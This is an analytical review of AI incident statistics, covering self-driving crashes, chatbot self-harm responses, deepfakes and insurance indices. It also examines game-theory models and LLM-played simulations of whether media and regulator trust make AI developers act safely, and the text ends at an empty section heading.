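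Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database (AIID) hardly rose and fell with the number of collisions that companies reported. From January 2019, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means they moved in step and 0 means they were unrelated. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

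Abraham and colleagues also compared the two records using six phases. They modelled these on the phases governments used during the pandemic, when case data were too poor for precise estimates.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very uncommon relative to use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
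| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A regulator might simply monitor a rare harm but send investigators when a harm is expanding rapidly. To assign each month to a phase, the researchers looked at how far its count was from the average for that series and whether counts had been rising. The AIID and DMV records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

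**kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

This figure is low partly because of how the phases are defined. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV record was never in that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. The two records could therefore match in only 39 months. They matched in 13, compared with about eight expected by chance.

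The two records also cover different events. The AIID's 75 self-driving incidents since 2014 come from several states and include crashes of Teslas under human supervision, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The DMV record covers only collisions in California, however minor. The low correlation shows that the AIID is a poor substitute for California's collision record, but it is weaker evidence about how well the AIID tracks serious incidents across the country.

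Abraham and colleagues say they compared 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74 months. Eighty-five months would end in January 2026, eleven months after their AIID data on self-driving cars end. If they treated those eleven months as having no AIID incidents, they created disagreement unrelated to press coverage. Removing those months would raise agreement only to about 18%, so their conclusion would probably still hold.

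The phases are sensitive to small changes in the boundary between them. The researchers give 0.3 standard deviations above average as the boundary between "mitigated" (harm under control) and "unmitigated" (harm out of control), but their published totals match a boundary of 0.5. The AIID averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above average, which is "unmitigated" under the first boundary but "mitigated" under the second. Changing the boundary from 0.3 to 0.5 relabels 26 of the 128 months since 2014.

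The AIID count can even rise when actual incidents fall. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute it to a burst of media coverage.

Finally, the researchers divided AIID incidents by the 23.4 million miles that self-driving cars covered in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The count was flat and the rate per mile fell, so they suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible but poorly supported, because the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), there were only 39 incidents, and they divided incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

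### Asking experts to choose the phase

Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistics alone could not identify the right phase and that panels of experts should decide, using the data as one input. They also want such announcements to be made more carefully because the public takes them seriously. When a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* reported the claim four days later as a study's finding.

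To show what experts could do, the researchers read the AIID's reports, set aside the Tesla incidents and identified three turning points in California. These were the first incident involving Waymo (Google's self-driving car project) in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. The researchers say the last two mark the period of greatest risk in the DMV record.

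This is a weak test of expert judgment. The researchers did the reading themselves, without a separate panel, and already knew the industry's history. Their statistical method found five turning points in the DMV record. The nearest to the researchers' two dates were December 2021 and August 2023, which were six months and two months away, respectively. About three-quarters of the months between January 2019 and February 2025 are within six months of a turning point, so a randomly chosen date would often match just as well.

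The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and that incidents therefore depend mainly on how much the cars drive. They acknowledge that their reading could therefore identify changes in how much the cars drove but not in the danger per mile. A better test would be to have several experts who had not seen the DMV record date the changes independently.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

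No mandatory record of deepfakes exists to compare with the AIID. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025. They measured exposure by the stars given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because software goes out of date, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

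After these adjustments, they found that counts rose in March 2022 and stayed above the earlier level for the next 43 months. They argue that the adjustment revealed the change a year earlier than the raw counts, which did not surge until 2023.

The March 2022 date is uncertain. In a separate check with the same 24-month half-life, the main rise began in September 2021. Half-lives of six and twelve months put it in February 2022, and a version that looked for smaller changes put the largest jump in January 2023. The researchers link the March 2022 date to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to date from 2023.

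Recorded incidents rose from fewer than one every three months before March 2022 to an average of 6.5 a month afterwards. That increase doesn't depend on stars, but the claim that incidents grew faster than use does. A star shows that someone was interested in a program, but not whether they used it or how many deepfakes they made. Stars on these projects also provide no information about commercial deepfake apps. The researchers tried several half-lives, but every version relied on the same stars.

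They also rescaled the exposure index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold. If people made thirty times as many deepfakes, the remaining threefold increase would appear in the model as something else, such as greater danger.

Adjusting for exposure can also make a period with many incidents look safe. Between February and September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the data. Because the exposure index had also risen, the version with smaller changes classified this period as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger had fallen or the index had grown too fast. For the whole 43 months, their six-phase rule gave "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any policy had reduced the risk.

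The researchers credit a TikTok policy change in August 2020 with a significant fall in deepfake risk, but one or two incidents could have produced that result. They compared only three months before the change with three months after it, at a time when the AIID was recording about one deepfake incident every three months.

### A precise question about chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues start with a question rather than an incident database. Their method, SORT, specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (what counts as harm) and the timeframe. Their main example is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage such thoughts or behaviour.

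They then estimate harm and exposure in two periods, and divide harm by exposure to get harm per use. The direction of change determines which of four trajectories applies.

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

A "mitigating" trajectory can still involve more harm overall, because use may grow faster than harm per use falls.

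For the chatbot example, the researchers started from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues turned this into annual totals in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were American.
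2. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. Dividing its American users by its share gives about 34 million American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. If 0.15% of them had one relevant conversation each week, there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. The researchers assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

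Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers classify this trend as mitigating.

The researchers found two individual cases in the AIID for 2024 and six for 2025, along with reports of safety tests and stories about wider patterns. The OECD's monitor (AIM) had one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Dividing six by 4 million would not give a detection rate, because most of the individual cases involve deaths or injuries, while the 4 million are conversations with inadequate responses, most of which probably did not lead to an injury.

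### Testing the chatbot estimate

The weakest assumption is the share of bad responses. The 20% and 8% figures are close to the 23% and 9% failure rates that OpenAI reported for two versions of GPT-5 in a test of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If chatbots fail one-tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the annual totals drop to 240,000 and 400,000. A regulator should not quote the 4 million figure as an estimate of how often chatbots fail people at risk of suicide.

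The trend is more robust. If ordinary conversations go wrong one-tenth as often as difficult ones in both years, the share of bad responses still falls by nearly half. This holds only if the models improved as much in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

Even on difficult conversations, the size of the improvement is uncertain. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but when OpenAI asked clinicians to compare the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If 60% of responses were bad until October 2025 and the rate then fell by 52%, there would have been about 6 million bad responses in 2025, and the share of responses that were bad would have been about a fifth lower than in 2024.

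The number of users has little effect on this trend. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the assumed share of bad responses, so harm divided by exposure equals that share. User numbers affect only how much each month counts towards the annual average. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. They acknowledge that companion services such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may behave differently.

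The annual totals also hide what happened during 2025. Applying the researchers' assumptions month by month gives roughly the following figures.

| Month | Relevant conversations | Share with bad responses | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 230,000 | 60% | 140,000 |
| July 2025 | 1.1 million | 60% | 650,000 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

The 2025 total is higher than the 2024 total, but by December the monthly number had returned to its level of almost two years earlier. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses reversals within a period.

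To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations that assumed each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. They reported weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations and rises in about 14%. The researchers treat the difference, about 68 percentage points, as their confidence in the direction of change. They divide that 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" and assign the remaining 32% or so to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

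The uncertainty factors are rough judgments, and the result depends heavily on them. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, "unclassifiable" rises to about 49% and "mitigating" falls to about 39%. The simulations also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so an error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out.

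### Cars and scams

Mengesha and colleagues have better data for self-driving cars, because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. Companies filed 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The researchers give "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The main weakness is the 2025 mileage, which the researchers estimated by dividing Waymo's published mileage by its share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone gives a 2025 rate of between roughly 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate. Unlike a conclusion drawn from the AIID, this one does not depend on journalists' interest in self-driving cars.

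The researchers declined to classify their three other examples: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. They did, however, apply a detection rate to the scams. They cite research suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, which means about 20 victims for every complaint. They applied this rate to complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and estimated about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

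It is unclear how many of these scams involved AI. Only about 4,400 of the 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. Dividing 4,400 by 4.8% gives about 92,000 victims, less than a tenth of the higher estimate. The 4.8% is also uncertain, because it comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017 and covers fraud in general.

### An index for insurers

Insurers need to know whether AI is becoming riskier to cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile for the most advanced general-purpose AI. Their incident index averages four series: relevant AIID incidents, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts, removed content and similar actions. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount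 of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26. Incidents relative to usage therefore fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level. When the researchers removed one series at a time, the 2025 figure ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. When they removed two, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, with very little data for 2023.

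These checks show that the result does not depend on one unusual series, but they cannot reveal a bias that several series share. Reports divided by use equal the incident rate times the detection rate, so some of the fall could come from lower detection. The incident rate fell by about 80% if detection stayed the same, by about 61% if detection halved, and not at all if detection fell by 80%. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage, which would make AI's improvement look larger than it was.

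The spread of models that reason at length before answering would also make the improvement look larger, because they process much more text per question and so inflate apparent use. Other biases could make the improvement look smaller. A company that looks harder for misuse will ban more accounts, and bans include cases in which the company prevented harm. Lawsuits may also have increased partly because lawyers became more interested in AI.

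The most like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's content moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation actions per message fell by only about 12.5%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. They treat the overall decline as evidence of direction only, because the index has just three annual data points and mixes actual harm, prevented harm and allegations.

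### No capture-recapture estimate

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of how many incidents the AI databases miss. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but do not use it.

One obstacle to correcting the counts is that databases have different inclusion rules. According to Agarwal and Nene, the AIAAIC Repository had 905 entries in May 2024 and the AIID had 657, and the two used different data fields. AIAAIC also accepts controversies about AI that the AIID's editors might reject. A researcher who treated those rejections as incidents the AIID had missed would underestimate the overlap between the databases and overestimate the total number of incidents.

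*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) takes a related approach to migrant deaths. It uses data on which reporting systems recorded each fatal incident and how many people died to estimate both unrecorded incidents and unrecorded deaths. Estimating victims as well as incidents would be useful for AI, since AIID entries vary so much in how many people they concern.

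### What a regulator can say about levels and trends

None of these studies gives a regulator a defensible national total for any kind of AI harm. For self-driving cars, the regulator can remove duplicate crash reports and publish the remaining count as a minimum. For self-harm involving chatbots, the count of confirmed cases is also a minimum, but it is so low that it gives almost no idea of the true number.

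Counts also do not show which company is most dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' risk disclosures, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A smaller firm may have few entries because it is safer or because journalists pay it less attention.

A regulator can check whether an apparent improvement is real by calculating how far detection would have had to fall to produce it. Reported self-driving crashes per mile fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025. If the true rate had stayed the same, the share of crashes detected would also have had to fall by about 42%, for example from 90% to 52%. That is unlikely if the reporting rules and companies' compliance with them did not change, so the regulator can be reasonably confident that crashes per mile fell.

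The drop in detection would have to be larger to explain the fall in the insurance index, for example from 10% to 2% over two years. But newspapers may not keep covering AI failures at the same rate, and the companies' figures change with their moderation policies. A regulator could say that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but not that AI became five times safer.

The chatbot estimate does not depend on incident reports, so the regulator would instead need each company's failure rate in a recent random sample of ordinary conversations. None of the three studies' estimates extends beyond 2025, so they do not cover models released in 2026.

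## When does public trust in incident reports make safety pay for developers?

A public record of AI incidents gives developers a financial reason to be careful only if unsafe developers lose something by appearing in it, most directly customers. Researchers have used evolutionary game theory to work out how many customers must act on such reports, and how accurate the reports must be, before safety pays.

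In an evolutionary game, each member of a population follows a rule of behaviour, called a strategy, and earns a payoff that depends on the strategies of those it meets. Now and then, members compare their payoffs with those of others in the same population and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Nobody has to be well informed or plan ahead. If careless developers earn more than careful ones, carelessness spreads. For very large populations, the standard "replicator" equation describes this process:

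**growth rate of a strategy's share = its payoff − the population's average payoff**

### A game between users, developers and the media

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no government regulator. In each round, one user meets one developer, whose product is either safe or unsafe. The developer earns *b* if the user adopts the product. Making it safe costs the developer *c*, whether or not the user adopts it. The user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart in advance.

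Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow unreliable media, which are right half the time and don't reduce the user's payoff. The rest follow reliable media, which investigate developers and identify their conduct correctly with probability *q*, but following them reduces the user's payoff by 0.1. A developer's earnings depend on which kind of user it meets.

| User's strategy | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | Gain from being safe |
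|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b − c | b | −c |
| Never adopt | −c | 0 | −c |
| Follow unreliable media | 0.5b − c | 0.5b | −c |
| Follow reliable media | qb − c | (1 − q)b | (2q − 1)b − c |

Only users who follow reliable media treat safe and unsafe developers differently. With everyone else, safety simply costs *c*. If *s* is the share of users who follow reliable media, a developer's average gain from being safe is s(2q − 1)b − c, so safety pays when

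**s > c ÷ ((2q − 1) × b)**

With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, safety pays only if at least 31% of users follow the media when the media are right 90% of the time, or 63% when they are right 70% of the time. At 60% accuracy the formula gives 125%, so safety cannot pay even if every user follows every report. Trust can make safety pay only if the media are right more than 62.5% of the time.

The share *s* includes only people whose decision to adopt depends on the report. Someone who believes a chatbot is dangerous but keeps using it has the same effect on its developer as someone who has never heard of the problem. If every user instead acted on reports with probability *t* and otherwise ignored them, *s* would equal *t*. Trust would then multiply the effect of a report, much as it multiplies the reported count in the extended epidemic model.

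### How safe conduct breeds blind trust

The number of users who follow the media depends on how many developers are safe. With the payoffs above and q = 0.9, a user's best strategy is to follow reliable media when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better never to adopt. Above it, unsafe products are so rare that it is not worth following the media to avoid them, and users do better to adopt everything.

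This produces a cycle:

1. Users follow reliable media, and unsafe developers lose customers.
2. Developers copy their safer rivals until nearly all products are safe.
3. Users who adopt everything do slightly better than those who pay for information, so blind trust spreads.
4. Unsafe developers exploit the blind trust and multiply, which makes reliable media worth following again.

In the simulations of very large populations, some cycles continued indefinitely and others never started. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. Once users have given up on a product, a developer who makes it safer only loses money. In one pair of simulations, with a safety cost of 0.2 and a media cost of 0.05, the cycle continued if 50% of developers were safe at the start, but the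 market collapsed if 45% were.

The 38.6% figure is a share of evenly spaced starting points. Nobody knows which of those points resemble the AI industry, so the figure is not the probability that a real market will collapse. The reported average cooperation rate of 0.54 is the mean of the share of developers who are safe and the rate at which users adopt, so a market in which every product was unsafe and everyone used it would score 0.5.

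The equation printed in the paper also has a problem. It multiplies each strategy's growth by one minus its share, a factor that does not belong in the standard equation. This leaves the threshold for *s* unchanged but could affect the 38.6%. It might also explain why cooperation in the simulations survived media costs of up to about 0.35, although with these payoffs a user never does best by following media that cost more than about 0.21.

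Collapse was less permanent in smaller populations. The researchers simulated 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally switched strategy at random. Even when every developer started unsafe and no user adopted anything, these populations repeatedly reached high levels of cooperation. In a real market, a new company or a curious customer might have the same effect as a random switch.

The game covers only harm to the person who uses the product. A user has a selfish reason to avoid a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but a fraudster has no such reason to avoid a deepfake tool, and an employer may not mind that its hiring software rejects qualified applicants. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say their model does not capture these wider harms. When the harm falls on people other than the user, customers' trust in incident reports may do little to make safety pay.

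### Allowing for missed incidents

In the media game, reports are equally likely to be wrong about safe and unsafe developers. Incident records are more lopsided, because they miss most incidents but probably contain fewer false accusations. The following extension is original and untested. Suppose reports flag an unsafe developer with probability *d* and a safe one with probability *f*, and users who follow the reports adopt any product whose developer has not been flagged. These users adopt a safe product with probability 1 − f and an unsafe one with probability 1 − d, so safety pays when

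**s > c ÷ ((d − f) × b)**

The original formula is the special case in which d = q and f = 1 − q. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1 as before, some examples are:

| Unsafe developers flagged (d) | Safe developers flagged (f) | Share of users who must follow the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% |
| 20% | 0% | Unattainable (125%) |
| 90% | 70% | Unattainable (125%) |

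If reports are all true but flag only 20% of unsafe developers, no amount of public trust makes safety pay. An unsafe developer keeps 80% of the customers who follow the reports, and losing the other 20% costs less than making the product safe. A newspaper hostile to the whole industry that flags 90% of unsafe developers and 70% of safe ones gives developers the same incentive, because being unsafe again raises the chance of being flagged by 20 percentage points.

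Users would not find such reports worth the cost of following them either. With the media game's payoffs, following the reports gains a user at most about 0.27 × (d − f) over the best alternative. At d = 20% and f = 0, that is about 0.05, or half the cost of following reliable media. A free official record would remove this cost, but developers would still have too little reason to be safe.

The probability *d* applies to developers, whereas the detection rate *p* applies to individual incidents. Suppose an unsafe developer has ten incidents a year and a safe one has two, both have equally many users, and incidents enter the record independently. If users avoid any developer with at least one recorded incident, then

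**d = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ and f = 1 − (1 − p)²**

| Detection rate (p) | d | f | Share of users who must follow the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2% | Unattainable |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 89% | 36% | 47% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 84% | Unattainable |

Better detection helps at first because it exposes more unsafe developers. But at a detection rate of 60%, nearly every developer has a recorded incident, so users who avoid every developer with one no longer reward safety. Avoiding only developers with three or more recorded incidents would solve this. That rule would flag about 99% of unsafe developers and no safe ones, and safety would pay if 25% of users followed it. At a detection rate of 5%, however, the same rule would flag only about 1% of unsafe developers. To judge how many recorded incidents should worry them, users need estimates of *p* and of how much people use each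 product.

### Who pays for accurate reports?

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues fix the quality of the media in advance. In an earlier paper by an overlapping group, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, commentators decide whether to investigate. Investigation costs them money but guarantees a correct recommendation. Commentators who do not investigate are wrong with some probability. A correct recommendation improves their reputation and a wrong one damages it, but only if users are following them. Investigation therefore pays when

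**share of users who follow × chance of error without investigating × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong) > cost of investigating**

If a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time, investigating lowers their payoff by 0.5 and all users follow them, the two reputation terms must add up to more than 1. If only a quarter of users follow them, the terms must add up to more than 4. Losing readers can therefore weaken developers' incentives to build safely in two ways, since fewer customers react to each report and journalists have less reason to report accurately. When reputational stakes were low in the simulations, accurate reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

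The effect of good journalism also depended on whom it covered. When commentators always reported accurately on developers, users followed the commentators, developers acted safely, and regulators stopped enforcing the rules because there was little need. When commentators reported on regulators, effective regulation remained necessary and survived unless it was very expensive.

### Trusting the regulator

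Users may find it easier to judge one regulator than dozens of developers. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled regulators who can either enforce the rules at a cost or cut corners. Effective regulators catch and punish every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts. Safety pays for developers when

**punishment × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who are effective > cost of safety**

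With a punishment of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, safety is worthwhile for developers only if the share of users who adopt multiplied by the share of regulators who are effective exceeds one-third. If every user adopts, for example, more than a third of regulators must be effective.

In the basic version, no regulators enforce the rules. They receive funding when users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything, so regulators who don't enforce always do better. Heavier punishment makes no difference because nobody imposes it. Everyone ends up using unsafe AI if it still benefits them a little, but nobody adopts AI at all if unsafe AI harms them.

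One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, this produced a cycle much like the one in the media game. Once developers became safe, regulators had nobody to catch and stopped enforcing the rules, and unsafe development returned.

The other remedy was conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation, so a regulator that cuts corners loses its funding. If all developers are safe and funding is worth 4, enforcement that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for the regulator as long as more than 12.5% of users are willing to adopt on this condition. In simulations with this low cost, conditional trust led to safe products, effective regulation and widespread adoption.

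When all developers are safe, even full adoption brings in only 4, so enforcement that costs 5 always runs at a loss. In this case, conditional trust failed to sustain safety. If unsafe AI was still mildly useful, conditional trust also reduced adoption, because users refused products that would have benefited them.

All of this depends on users knowing which regulators are effective before they decide. Incident counts are a poor guide because a thorough regulator may publish a higher count than a less thorough one. An independent estimate of each regulator's detection rate would be more useful.

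### Trust as reduced checking

In the games above, users decide once whether to adopt. People who use an AI system every day can also check its work, and they tend to check less as they come to trust it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as this reduction in checking. Their users meet the same developer for ten rounds. Some always adopt without checking, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop using a product they find unsafe. A more trusting group checks until it sees three safe rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. A more distrustful group stops using an unsafe product and, after three unsafe rounds, checks only a quarter of the time whether the developer has improved.

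Let *v* be the penalty for an unsafe developer and *r* the number of rounds. If every user either adopts blindly or starts by checking, the payoffs in the paper imply that safety pays when

**share of users who check > (c − v) ÷ ((b − v) × (1 − 1/r))**

With b = 4, c = 0.5, v = 0.1 and r = 10, just over 11% of users have to check for safety to pay. The media game's threshold is much higher, at 31%, mainly because adoption is worth only four times the cost of safety there, compared with eight times here. Checks here are also always accurate, and an unsafe developer loses a checking user for nine of the ten rounds.

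A few vigilant users can therefore protect the rest if the cost of checking is low. In simulations of very large populations with these values, developers became safe when this cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe behavior as users relaxed and became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, which is a quarter of what a user gains from a safe product, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users then abandoned the technology.

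Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with simulated users and developers that learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Developers stayed safe at higher checking costs, because some users kept trying different strategies and so kept checking. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers were still safe when users and developers chose at random 10% of the time, but safety collapsed with the original 1%.

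If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, developers stay safe even when nobody checks. But in this model, the penalty applies whenever a user adopts an unsafe product, so the authorities never miss a case. The researchers acknowledge that their model doesn't account for incidents being only partly visible.

### Experiments with language models

Some researchers have replaced the simple strategies in these games with language models, which choose what to do from a description of the game and its payoffs. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the users, developers and regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' game. In single-round games, conditional trust made GPT-4o more likely to trust as a user and to comply as a developer or regulator. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, whose users refused to adopt,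 developers were unsafe and regulators cut corners, even when enforcement reduced regulators' payoffs only slightly.

GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so over ten rounds. When the researchers gave one player a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, and kept trust conditional, developers in both models mostly built unsafe products and users didn't adopt them. Balabanova and colleagues used the same two models for their media game. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. But when commentators investigated regulators, developers were unsafe more often than predicted.

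These experiments are weak evidence about people or companies. If conditional trust can help or harm depending on which model plays the game, the result may reflect the models' training more than the incentives. Newer models may not be better substitutes for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models reason towards the choices game theory recommends and away from what people do.

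Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a more detailed market with six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers, a regulator, funders and the media. Language models can play the organisations, while consumers follow fixed rules. Bad press makes more consumers look at alternatives, but does not directly make them less satisfied with a product. This is more realistic than a market in which everyone who sees a warning leaves at once. Some facts are hidden, such as how capable each company's AI really is, but news of incidents reaches consumers, the regulator, funders and the media. The researchers used the simulation to study the design of AI tests and describe it as a source of hypotheses, so it does not show whether trust in incident reports makes companies safer. Hiding a share of the incidents and varying that share could help answer that question.

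### Which results depend on what people know?

The game-theory papers make different assumptions about who discovers unsafe conduct and how reliably.

| Model | Who discovers unsafe conduct | How reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Media of fixed quality | Right with probability q |
| Balabanova and colleagues | Media that choose whether to investigate | Always right if they investigate |
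| Alalawi and colleagues | Regulators whose reputation users may know | Effective regulators miss nothing |
| Bashir and colleagues | Users who pay to check | Every check is right |

The danger of blind trust does not depend much on these assumptions. Whether the information comes from journalists, users' own checks or regulators rewarded for catching offenders, vigilance seems unnecessary when developers act safely, and unsafe developers can then return. The exception is when developers face an inescapable penalty larger than the cost of safety. High information costs also undermine safety in every version, whoever bears them. But The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all four papers, which share many assumptions, and none of them fits its model to data from a real market. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be.

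The case for relying on the media alone is more fragile because it requires journalists to identify most unsafe developers and users to abandon the named developers' products. Conditional trust in regulators is also fragile, since it works when enforcement is cheap but can backfire when enforcement is expensive.

Missed incidents weaken penalties as well as reports, but a legislature can compensate by raising the fine. If the authorities catch only 20% of unsafe developers, a fine of 1 costs an unsafe developer 0.2 on average, so the fine would have to exceed 2.5 to justify spending 0.5 on safety. The public can't compensate in the same way, because the share of users who follow incident reports can't exceed 100%. But larger fines also give developers more reason to hide incidents, which could push the 20% lower.

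## What evidence is there that publicised incidents change developers' conduct?

In game-theory models, developers act safely if unsafe ones lose enough from bad publicity. In practice, that loss could come through users, regulators, courts, investors, insurers or staff. The evidence on AI mostly shows that a developer changed course after an incident, but rarely that publicity was the reason, since the developer may have been reacting to the fault itself or have already planned the change. Stronger evidence comes from mining, workplace safety and heart surgery, where researchers could compare organisations that faced publicity with similar ones that did not.

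### Most incidents bring no official response

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries in the AIID. Editors had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the developer or the organisation using the system. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. The rest recorded the reactions of victims and politicians, or quoted companies that had answered a journalist or regulator, often by blaming someone else.

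The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's admission that its Gemini model had produced inaccurate historical images. The companies said they intended to learn from the incidents, but did not explain what they would do differently.

A company can also fix a fault without announcing it, so these figures understate how often companies change their conduct. But *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from another database, also found few corrective measures.

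The clearest change that Richards and colleagues describe came from a police force rather than a developer. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, one of those arrested, bars officers from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition match. This is unusually direct evidence that his arrest led to the change, because the settlement itself contains the new rule.

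### Crashes and regulators

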